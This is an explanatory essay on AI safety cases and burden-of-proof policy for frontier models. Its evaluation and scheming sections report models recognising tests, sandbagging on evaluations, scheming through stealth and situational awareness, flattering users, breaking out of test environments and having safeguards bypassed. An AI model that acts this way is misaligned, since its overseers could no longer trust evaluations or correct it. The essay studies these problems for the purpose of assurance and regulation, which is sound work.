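# What policy should follow from the immaturity of AI safety evidence?

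## What is AI assurance, and what is missing from its science?

AI assurance is the work of using evidence and argument to give people such as regulators, customers or a company's own board justified confidence that an AI system is acceptably safe. The idea comes from engineering, where the makers of aircraft and nuclear reactors must convince people outside the design team that their products are safe before anyone may use them. In AI, the debate mostly concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable yet built, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies, governments and critics broadly agree that nobody can yet assure such a model to the standard of an aircraft, but they disagree about what should follow.

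Assurance usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and the practice has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. A case applies only to its stated setting, so one written for a chatbot that runs on its maker's servers, behind filters, does not cover the same model once anyone can download it. A safety case also needs a standard for "safe enough". *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to apply the method to catastrophic AI risk, suggests that a developer should put the probability of catastrophe below some threshold, for example 0.1%, over a "deployment window", after which assessors would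 look again.

Much of the evidence in an AI safety case comes from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous. How much these tests reveal depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. A model that fails a task on the first plain request may succeed when given a web browser and a hundred attempts.

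### From a test to a claim

In an invented example, a company wants to release a model and claims that it cannot help a novice attack a power grid. The company hires a red team, people who play the attacker, to list the ways a novice might use the model to black out a city. One is to trick an operator into giving up a password; another is to find a flaw in the software that runs a substation. The red team can't try these on a real grid, so it designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them would also fail at a real attack. The main task is to get from an office computer to the control system of a simulated electricity company. The red team gives the model tools, many attempts and extra training on demonstrations of similar break-ins, but it still fails.

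They then run a trial in which twenty novices attempt the task with the model and twenty with only a search engine. Nobody in either group succeeds. The trial measures what *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) calls harmful capability uplift, the change in a person's capacity to cause harm when a frontier model assists them.

None of these results is about a power grid, so they could all be correct and the claim still be false. To get from the results to the claim, the company has to add several assumptions, which Clymer and colleagues set out as steps of the argument. It must assume that the proxy tasks are no harder than the real attack and that the extra training drew out what the model can do. It must also assume that the model will not gain new abilities after release, and that the red team is about as good at thinking of attacks as the people who will actually use the model. Clymer and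 colleagues say the last assumption could be difficult to justify, because outsiders will keep inventing new "scaffolding", the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools.

The company has argued that the model cannot cause the harm, whatever it or its users intend. Clymer and colleagues call this an inability argument and distinguish three other kinds. In a control argument, the developer claims that the model cannot cause the harm given the measures around it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model will not cause the harm, even if it could, because it reliably behaves as intended. A deference argument rests on the judgement of AI advisers that are at least as credible as human decision-makers. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four roughly in this order as models grow more powerful. They rate sixteen example arguments on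 how practical they are, how much confidence they could give and whether they would still hold for very powerful systems, and none gets the top rating on all three.

### Four gaps

An engineer can work out from the drawings roughly what load a bridge will carry, but AI developers have no validated capability model, meaning a model, checked against outcomes, that predicts what an AI system will be able to do as training inputs such as data and computing power change. Developers can forecast fairly well how much better a larger model will become at predicting text, but they cannot tell from that whether it will be able to break into a substation. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, traces part of the difficulty to training itself, whose mathematical objectives capture only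 some of what developers intend. It also describes how much recent progress has come from refining models after the initial training or letting them compute for longer before they answer, which a forecast based on the size of the training run would miss. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that a frontier system's abilities also vary with prompting, attached tools and the other systems it works with, so a forecast would need to account for the setting too. The company in the example therefore cannot predict whether its next model will pass the proxy task, or tell how close the present one came.

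The second gap is that tests show what a model did, not the most it can do. A model that reaches the simulated control system even once has the ability to do so, but a hundred failures may only mean that the testers prompted it badly. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, write that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that could happen, so most evaluations tend to underestimate the danger. They cite GPT-4o, whose excessive flattery OpenAI's evaluations missed in April 2025, and which went on to affirm some users in unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. They also cite a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use. Both examples concern how models behave and how well their safeguards hold, not raw ability,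 but the same reasoning applies to ability.

Testers can uncover abilities that plain questioning misses by removing a model's trained habit of refusing, giving it tools or slightly altering its internal workings. Clymer and colleagues think the best such check is to train the model further on human demonstrations. If it still fails, they think it very probably lacks the ability, at least for the strategies in the demonstrations. These methods raise the lower bound on a model's abilities but do not produce an upper bound, and Bengio and colleagues conclude in the Singapore document that established methods cannot provide high-confidence assurance about a model's worst case.

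Models may also recognise tests, or their makers may train them towards the tests. Bengio and colleagues report that when Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, evaluated Claude 4.6, the model frequently said that it seemed to be under evaluation. Apollo therefore concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of the model's actual alignment. Experimenters have also observed "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on an evaluation than elsewhere. A model that recognised the simulated electricity company as a test might fail on purpose. It is unclear how often this happens outside experiments, or whether future models will recognise well-designed tests.

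Training a model towards a test causes a different problem. It inflates scores on ability tests, but that error is at least cautious for a safety claim, because it overstates what the model can do. On a test of good conduct, a model may learn to pass without learning the conduct, which would make it look safer than it is. This problem weakens trustworthiness arguments most.

Even if every test in the example were sound, the company would still need to turn its results into a probability of harm, and no agreed method exists for doing so. Zero successes among twenty novices is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 14%. To bring that upper limit below 0.1%, the company would need to test about 3,000 novices and see no successes. Even that result would cover only a single attempt on a simulated network. The chance of a real blackout over a year also depends on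 how many people try, how well real grids are defended, and how many attackers would have succeeded without the model.

Evaluators seldom collect even the first of these ingredients. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, few current evaluations measure how much a model adds to what people could do with conventional tools. Test scores alone are a poor substitute. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers tuned models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Mature safety-critical industries often require a system to meet a numerical reliability threshold, but computer scientists cannot yet offer a robust, quantified assurance that an AI system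 will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

### How widely people share the diagnosis

Few specialists would dispute most of this. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, had more than 100 expert contributors. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, and its reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The report says that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. It also says that evidence that risk management practices work in the real world remains limited, and that there is no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before the model is released. The Singapore document of July 2026, with contributors from 13 countries, similarly describes evaluation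 as an immature field and says that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability. Anthropic has also admitted that the science of evaluating models is underdeveloped.

These verdicts are not fully independent, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the international report and sat on the steering committee in Singapore, and several writers worked on both. The agreement of companies with products to sell is probably stronger evidence, since they would gain from being able to say the opposite.

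It is harder to establish how long the gaps will last. A small survey of researchers who work on safety cases, published in January 2026, concluded that developers can already make rudimentary cases for some risks, but that comprehensive ones are unlikely for four years or more. The survey quotes email replies from only two people, Joshua Clymer (lead author of the 2024 paper) and an anonymous expert, and relies on published work for the rest. The four-year figure comes from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, who doubts that within that time companies can secure their systems well enough or deal with models that scheme, meaning models that pursue hidden aims of their own. Clymer expects no high assurance against extinction-level threats from vastly superhuman AI for at least five years, because nobody can build such systems and be wrong about them many times over. But Clymer also thinks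 that companies could already give high assurance against the misuse of their models for chemical and biological weapons, and that a couple of years of careful research might justify more than 90% confidence in the safety of a superintelligent system. These estimates are informed opinion, with no forecasting record behind them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gave no date, but similarly held that rudimentary cases are feasible now and that cases for future systems will probably need significant research breakthroughs.

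Clymer dissented in the same survey, saying that developers could build comprehensive safety cases today but that publishing them is more work than it is worth. This is consistent with the five-year estimate, because a comprehensive case need not be reassuring. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object more deeply that much of the fault lies with AI researchers' methods. They argue that the AI field adopted the term "safety case" but left out most of the practice. Safety engineers build a case from the first design decisions until the system is scrapped, whereas AI researchers tend to write one at release, and it amounts to saying that tests found nothing wrong. The argument that an aircraft is safe to fly rests mainly on the choices its engineers made throughout development to reduce the chance of harm, and only in small part on test planes not having crashed.

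If they are right, companies could repair some of the weakness now, without a scientific advance. The *International AI Safety Report* provides some support for this, citing research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats. But the first gap also affects this remedy, because nobody has a validated way to calculate what a filtered dataset will leave a model unable to do, as an aircraft designer can calculate what a thicker spar does for a wing.

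Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma, in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for proof may leave society exposed. People who accept the same diagnosis disagree about what should follow. Some would let a company deploy a model only if it can make an inability argument. Others would add a large safety margin between a system's measured state and the point judged dangerous. Those who think nobody can responsibly set such a margin call for a pause in training or deploying more capable models, while advocates of pacing would slow the growth of capabilities by rule or agreement without halting it. Supporters of iterative deployment expect the missing evidence to come from use, as a company releases successive models, watches what happens and corrects faults before the next release. Still others propose rules meant mainly to produce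 better evidence. The underlying dispute is over whether the developer must prove that its model is safe or the regulator must prove that it is not.

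## Who should carry the burden of proof when evidence is weak?

Suppose the company in the power-grid example takes its results to two regulators. The first allows a model's release unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, and approves this one because nobody has. The second forbids release until the company shows that the model is safe. It refuses, because the results don't rule out a true success rate of 14% among novices. The regulators agree on the facts and differ only in their default, the decision that stands when the evidence is inconclusive. While the science of testing is immature, the default will decide many cases.

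A burden-of-proof rule sets who must prove something and how strong the proof must be. Proposals under discussion in the United States, none of which is law, combine these in different ways. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) describes a draft by Anthropic that would let the government block a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. This draft puts the burden on the government and sets a high bar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have discussed letting the government block certain models judged unsafe, a decision companies could challenge in federal court. In the House, three members have outlined a SAFE AI Act with emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. One of them, Celeste Maloy,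 said companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before wide use (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

### The case for waiting

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), defends the first default. His *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) argues that lawmakers should keep to the existing rules for computer systems until they understand the marginal risk of AI, meaning what it adds to the risks of earlier technology. a16z's *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used* calls for agencies to have the resources to enforce existing criminal, consumer protection and antitrust law against people who use AI to break it.

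Casado points to two false alarms. Many people called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but companies have since run far more powerful models for years, and Casado sees minimal effects on security threats. Others feared that deepfakes would skew the 2024 US presidential election, but Casado saw no meaningful example of this. Casado has a financial interest here and has acknowledged the bias, as Fortune (2024) reported.

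The GPT-2 example is weak evidence about much more capable models. By November 2026 Sara Jacobs, another sponsor of the House outline, was complaining that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", according to her office. Such incidents fall far short of a catastrophe, but they make it harder to call the discussion of marginal risk hypothetical, as Casado did two years earlier.

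Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) make a milder version of the argument in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argue that "highly committal" policy should meet a high evidentiary standard, because major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risk may do more harm than good. They do not say which policies count as highly committal.

They still want governments to act. They recommend research on marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds beyond tools such as search engines, along with early-warning tests in laboratories and reports of misuse after release. They suggest that a registry of capable models might help. Their most useful idea is probably to agree in advance on a blueprint that matches possible conditions, such as a specific dangerous ability, to policy responses. People who disagree about how likely a condition is could still agree on what to do if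 it arises.

Waiting for observed harm makes least sense for extinction, which nobody could observe and then correct. The alternative is to act on forecasts, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that these are little better than guesses. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids using the frequency of small ones and the physics of impact, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and human control. That leaves personal judgement, which policymakers might still trust if the forecaster had a good enough record.

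Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a forecasting track record would not help. One forecaster always knows the true probability of an event. The other also knows it but never reports less than 1%, so would rate a one-in-a-million danger as 1%. It would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure the first forecaster scored better on a standard measure. That figure assumes the two answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, roughly 100,000 should be enough, but no forecasting tournament comes close to that either.

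Forecasts of extinction from AI vary widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with the middle half of their answers running from 0.25% to 12%. "Superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions, gave a median of 0.38%. If Narayanan and Kapoor had to trust either group, they would trust the superforecasters more.

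Later results complicate that advice. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved. Accuracy on these questions did not correlate significantly with beliefs about extinction, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's main point. But both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. A low estimate of the danger may therefore be too low if it is based on an expectation of slow progress.

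Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the burden of evidence falls on those who would restrict AI, because a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Unreliable risk forecasts alone do not support this conclusion. As one reader replied under the essay, uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or that they would increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor also claim. Their conclusion depends on their principle about freedom, and people exposed to a danger they did not choose could appeal to a similar principle.

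### Why waiting may not bring the evidence

The case for waiting assumes that better evidence will arrive in time. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that requiring strong evidence before regulating can delay that evidence, because companies hold much of it and have reasons not to share it. For example, in February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it. Lawyers also advise companies against writing down hazards, because an engineer's worried email can lose them a lawsuit. Some of the evidence a legislature is waiting for may therefore never be recorded.

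The available evidence is also skewed. Researchers can easily measure whether a model insults a demographic group, but its subtler associations are harder to measure, and its effects on society are harder still. Technology companies employ or fund many of the researchers. Casper and colleagues point out that the 2024 proposal did not disclose the industry affiliations of five of its seventeen authors, including a vice president at Meta and co-founders of AI companies. The authors later added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them. Their failure to disclose these affiliations does not refute their argument.

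Casper and colleagues also draw parallels with tobacco and fossil fuels. They place a 2024 letter opposing SB 1047 beside 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco and a 1990 paper opposing climate action, and invite readers to guess which is which. The three sound alike, but by 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so calling for more proof meant denying existing evidence. Both sides of the AI debate accept that the evidence is thin. Just as Casado chose alarms that proved false, Casper and colleagues chose warnings that proved right. The ozone layer, which they also mention, is a closer parallel, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and their prediction led people to look for it.

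Casper and colleagues base their practical proposal on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food, while process regulation limits how they go about it, as a requirement for nutrition labels does. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because they produce information and usually cost much less.

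They list 15 goals of this kind. Governments would set up AI institutes and require developers to register frontier models, report serious incidents, and document things like risk assessments, security measures, computing power and shutdown procedures. Outsiders would also assess the risks, and the law would protect whistleblowers. Courts could spot a careless company by comparing its documents with those of its competitors.

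By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the goals and partly adopted five as of February 2025. China and South Korea had each fully adopted three, and Britain and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a government AI institute. No country let courts make the comparison. The marks for Brazil and Canada relied partly on bills that had not become law. The count is now old, but in November 2026 US federal rules on safety frameworks and incident reporting still existed only as part of an outline.

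Casper and colleagues and the seventeen academics disagree less than the polemic suggests. Both want more transparency and better monitoring, and they differ mainly over whether governments should require them now. All seventeen, with three others, have since argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) that policy should also help generate evidence. Casper and colleagues are probably right that registration costs little, though outside assessments and regular monitoring would cost more. Their goals do not specify what to do with a model while the evidence accumulates, since a company could register it, document it and release it the same day.

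### Making the developer prove safety

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose shifting the burden of proof to developers. A regulator would list the types of harm that concern it and set an acceptable probability for each, and a developer would have to show that its activities keep the risk below that level. They suggest 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of human control over AI systems, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock. These numbers are only illustrations, and they lack the time period that a real rule would need, because a risk of 1 in 100,000 per day is very different from the same risk per century.

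This approach is modelled on nuclear regulation. Wasil and colleagues note that American reactor designers must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. They propose that AI developers combine evidence from a model's behaviour, its internal workings and its training. In one proposed test, a developer would receive 100 models, some trained to disobey whenever they inferred that nobody was paying attention. The developer would have to identify these from their internal workings, using only cases in which all the models behaved identically. Regulators would also assess the company itself, including its security against theft, safety culture and emergency plans.

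No developer could meet the numerical standard today. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) judged methods for assessing the risk "too nascent for good quantitative analysis", and the gaps in testing have not closed since. In the power-grid example, about 300,000 novices would have to try and fail before the company could conclude that the success rate was below 1 in 100,000. Nuclear engineers calculate such figures from a plant's design and the failure rates of its parts, but AI developers have no equivalent calculation.

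Wasil and colleagues concede much of this, writing that research on the internal workings of models had not yet produced a finding that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and that formal guarantees for frontier systems were rare. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) predicts that inability arguments, one of the easier ways to argue that a system is safe, will probably no longer work for the most capable systems.

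If nobody can meet a standard, enforcing it halts development until the science improves. Someone who thinks the danger is great may welcome that, but should defend it as a halt. A regulator could instead relax the standard. The engineering rules that Wasil and colleagues cite accept qualitative estimates, so a regulator might accept a well-argued case without numerical estimates, though it would then have to rely on its own judgement of the argument. It could also apply the standard only to the most dangerous projects. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes requiring affirmative safety cases before each new stage of a government-run project to build AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas.

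One reason to put the burden of proof on developers does not depend on any numerical estimate. Developers have the models, the test results and the money, while outsiders have limited access to the evidence, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among the obstacles to good policy. A company that must persuade a regulator before releasing its model has a reason to run a much larger trial. If it may release the model anyway, it has little to gain from the trial and could be harmed by bad results.

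### When is a halt worth its cost?

Simple decision theory can show how strong the evidence should be before a regulator halts a model. Suppose the regulator must either halt the model or let it proceed, and the model is either safe or dangerous, where "dangerous" means that proceeding would lead to a catastrophe. Halting a safe model causes a loss of *c*, the benefits it would have brought. Letting a dangerous one proceed causes a loss of *L*. The two correct decisions cause no loss.

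| | Model is safe | Model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | *c* | 0 |
| Proceed | 0 | *L* |

If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, halting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c* and proceeding has an expected cost of *pL*. Halting is better when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

If the catastrophe would be nine times as bad as a needless halt (*L* = 9*c*), the regulator should halt the model when the probability of danger exceeds 10%. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. Neither case requires the regulator to think the model is probably dangerous. As *L* grows, the threshold approaches zero, and the developer has to show the danger is very unlikely, as under affirmative safety.

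The formula also shows how bad a catastrophe must be, relative to a needless halt, to justify a given threshold. A threshold of 1 in 100,000 makes sense if the catastrophe would be about 100,000 times as bad. If the halt would cost $1 billion, the catastrophe would have to cost about $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy. That is plausible for a global catastrophe but far too high for a regional blackout.

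A regulator usually has more options than proceeding or halting, however. Suppose that *L* = 99*c* and *p* is 0.5%. Proceeding then has an expected cost of about 0.50*c*, compared with about 1.00*c* for halting. Adding a safeguard that costs 0.1*c* and halves *p* would bring the total expected cost of proceeding down to about 0.35*c*. Measures that help society withstand an attack could instead reduce *L*, which would raise the value of *p* above which halting is better than proceeding.

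The formula also treats the decision as final, although the regulator could gather more evidence first. In the same example, a perfect test would let the regulator avoid both mistakes, so it would be worth up to about 0.50*c*, half the loss from a needless halt. Real tests are worth less, but this is still a reason to gather information before choosing, as Casper and colleagues recommend. The regulator might also learn something by letting the model proceed, provided that people can survive and correct the first serious mistake.

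The hardest problem is estimating *p*. The two medians from the 2022 tournament illustrate this, although they concern extinction by 2100 and not the release of one model. At the experts' 3%, a halt is worthwhile if the catastrophe would be more than about 32 times as bad as a needless halt. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, it would have to be more than about 262 times as bad. For ratios between those two, a regulator who believes the experts should halt, while one who believes the superforecasters should proceed. The tournament's results so far give little reason to prefer either group.

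A regulator that refuses to use a probability, as Narayanan and Kapoor advise for extinction, must still decide whether to let the model proceed. If it does so and cares about expected costs, it is acting as though *p* were below the threshold. If it considers only the worst outcome, it will halt the model whenever *L* exceeds *c*, however remote the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor liken this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake outweighs any doubt about whether God exists. They prefer policies that work across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader who replied to them asked that such policies also do good if the risk is high, which is a harder test for a policy that rules out in advance any restriction on AI development.

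## Can safety cases rest on showing that a model lacks dangerous abilities?

A regulator who cannot estimate the probability of a catastrophe might prefer a rule that doesn't require the estimate. If a model is incapable of causing the harm, the probability is close to zero, no matter who uses the model or how it tends to behave. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes arguments that a model lacks dangerous abilities as the simplest and best understood kind, and says that developers mostly rely on them already, openly or not. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, wrote in *Safety cases at AISI* (2024) that existing models lacked the abilities needed for severe risks. One such risk is irreversible loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their intentions.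 AISI therefore considered tests of ability enough for the time being, but said that nobody could yet write a full safety case for much more advanced models.

One could conclude that, until the science improves, companies should build and release only models they have shown to be incapable of the harm. This is attractive because nobody would have to trust a company's safeguards or a model's good behaviour. Neither Goemans and colleagues nor AISI went that far, and AISI instead began research into other kinds of argument.

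### From a risk model to "cannot"

Goemans and colleagues at AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote a safety case template for the risk of cyberattacks. Its top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They put no number on "unacceptable", because a number would imply more precision than current methods allow. They divide the claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to test, and list "defeaters", ways a claim could be false despite the evidence.

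The developer starts with risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, someone with technical knowledge but no expertise in security uses the AI system to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, and becomes as effective as an apprentice in cybersecurity. The developer must test at least the easiest routes to harm. Goemans and colleagues reason that if the model can't help with those, it is unlikely to be dangerous by harder routes. This assumes that what is hard for people is also hard for models, which may be wrong. A model that fails an apprentice's exercise might still do damage by searching far more code than a person could read.

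The reasoning also covers only familiar attacks, since a developer cannot design a test for an attack nobody has thought of. For novel attacks, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, a plan for revising the safety case and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. They concede that harm could occur before the company responds, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Even this template for an inability argument therefore depends partly on what the company does after release. A rule that accepted only evidence of inability would have to reject the template or ignore novel attacks.

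For familiar attacks, the developer chooses proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string of characters. One set tests whether the model can find flaws and another whether it can exploit them. To set the pass mark, evaluators need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only a search engine. Evaluators could face commercial pressure to pick exercises on which the model does badly. Testing skills separately may also fail to show what the model can do by combining them.

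In some tests, people work with the model through a chat window, and in others the model works as an agent, with or without hints. A developer may need both, because an attacker with technical skills could build an agent that achieves more than they could by chatting with the model. Testers should keep improving the prompts, tools and training until further effort brings little gain. How hard they must try depends on the attacker. An amateur will do little to draw out a model's abilities, but a state might train it on a private collection of software flaws that the testers have never seen. The testers must also rule out sandbagging, which Goemans and colleagues still considered hypothetical in 2024.

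If the model stays below the pass mark, the developer reasons back from the failed tests to the top claim, as in the power-grid example. Some steps in that reasoning have no evidence behind them. For example, Goemans and colleagues assume that weak elicitation and sandbagging are the only important reasons a score might be misleadingly low. They also treat every claim as either true or false, and suggest that developers might later assign probabilities. Using probabilities could make a large difference. If a case depended on six independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, there would be only about a 74% chance that all six were true. If any of them were false, the developer would no longer have shown that the model is safe, though it might still be.

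### DeepMind's case about scheming

Google DeepMind has used the same kind of argument for scheming, a model's pursuit of hidden aims. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming when used inside the company.

The argument is that a scheming model would need both stealth (the ability to get around oversight) at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness (an understanding of itself and its circumstances) to cause severe harm. It concludes that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause this harm because it lacks at least one of these abilities. Showing that either is missing would be enough, so DeepMind does not need to know what goals the model has. The researchers tested for both abilities with proxy tasks, including some that measured whether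 the model would use knowledge of its situation to lift the constraints on it. It did not reliably show either ability. DeepMind also reported in the model card, its published summary of tests, that an experimental version had not reached the level that would trigger an alert.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a later review of the case, on which six outside reviewers spent about four person-months. They used Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method meant to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and arguing it unusually clearly, but found serious gaps.

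The reviewers questioned DeepMind's claim that a scheming model would need exceptional stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers found no case studies or formal threat modelling to support this, and offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and lost more than $460 million. In both cases, people with access to an important system caused the damage without needing stealth, because the system's ordinary controls failed.

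The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures were both accidents, and Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the financial threshold for severe harm. But the CrowdStrike failure alone shows that people under ordinary oversight can cause severe harm. A scheming model might only need to disguise its sabotage as a similar mistake.

Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked situational awareness and stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. The situational awareness tests were narrow, the stealth tests overlapped, and DeepMind had not proved that the model was not sandbagging. Possible sandbagging is a particular problem for a safety case about scheming, because a model needs some situational awareness and stealth to recognise a test and fail it convincingly.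 The tests are therefore least reliable for models that have these abilities.

The scope of the case was also unclear. DeepMind did not define severe harm, say what tools the model would have, or explain whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to its own staff or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not tell whether the case had influenced any decision to deploy the model. DeepMind may have unpublished answers, since the reviewers had little contact with it. The reviewers also set out to show that the system was unsafe. They describe the shortcomings as typical of the field.

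Two of the reviewers' observations matter more for a rule that accepts only inability arguments. The first is that the case relies on human oversight, which makes it partly a control argument. The second is that some of the abilities in question are also useful. Situational awareness makes a model a better agent, and deception requires an understanding of other minds that also helps in ordinary conversation. DeepMind is therefore trying to give its models some of the abilities that its safety case depends on them lacking.

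### What a failed test can rule out

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute question whether tests can support inability arguments at all. Their paper *Declare and Justify* (2024) lists ten assumptions that such arguments usually leave unstated. Three concern existing models and are much the same as the company's assumptions about threats, proxy tasks and elicitation in the power-grid example. The other seven concern forecasts of what future models will do. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, have outside experts review them, and halt development if the justifications are inadequate. They think many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified, so their proposal would probably stop much frontier AI development.

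*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of weak elicitation. On one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write data outside the memory set aside for it. With new scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes the same problem in more recent models. When the consultancy Booz Allen tested the models on breaking into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished, until a cheap piece of software around the models closed the gap. A safety case that relied on the first ranking to call the other 17 models incapable would soon have been wrong.

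Barnett and Thiergart concede that tests could, in principle, rule out misuse. Evaluators would only need to be better than attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. A company can help give them this advantage by letting them train the model further and use a version that was not trained to refuse requests, while giving the public only monitored access. The advantage disappears if someone steals the model or the company lets people download it. A well-funded state may also be able to draw out abilities that the evaluators could not.

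Loss of control is harder to rule out, because the model itself might find and use abilities that its testers missed. Further training on demonstrations can draw out a model's ability to do things that people can already do, but nobody can demonstrate an attack that no human has invented. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that current methods cannot rule out harm from loss of control, even with much more effort.

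Feakins and colleagues criticise the template of Goemans and colleagues for giving no argument that connects its evidence to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. This omission matters because it is in the weakest part of the template, which relies on monitoring instead of testing.

They also object to turning safety cases into fixed standards. In British safety regulation, the regulator sets a goal and the developer argues that its system meets it. Engineers first try to eliminate a hazard, then reduce its likelihood or severity, and then record the remaining risk and who has accepted it. They stop reducing the risk when the cost of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit, a principle called "as low as reasonably practicable". An inability-only rule would accept only the first step, so an engineer who could not eliminate a danger would get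 none of the credit that nuclear regulators give for guarding against it.

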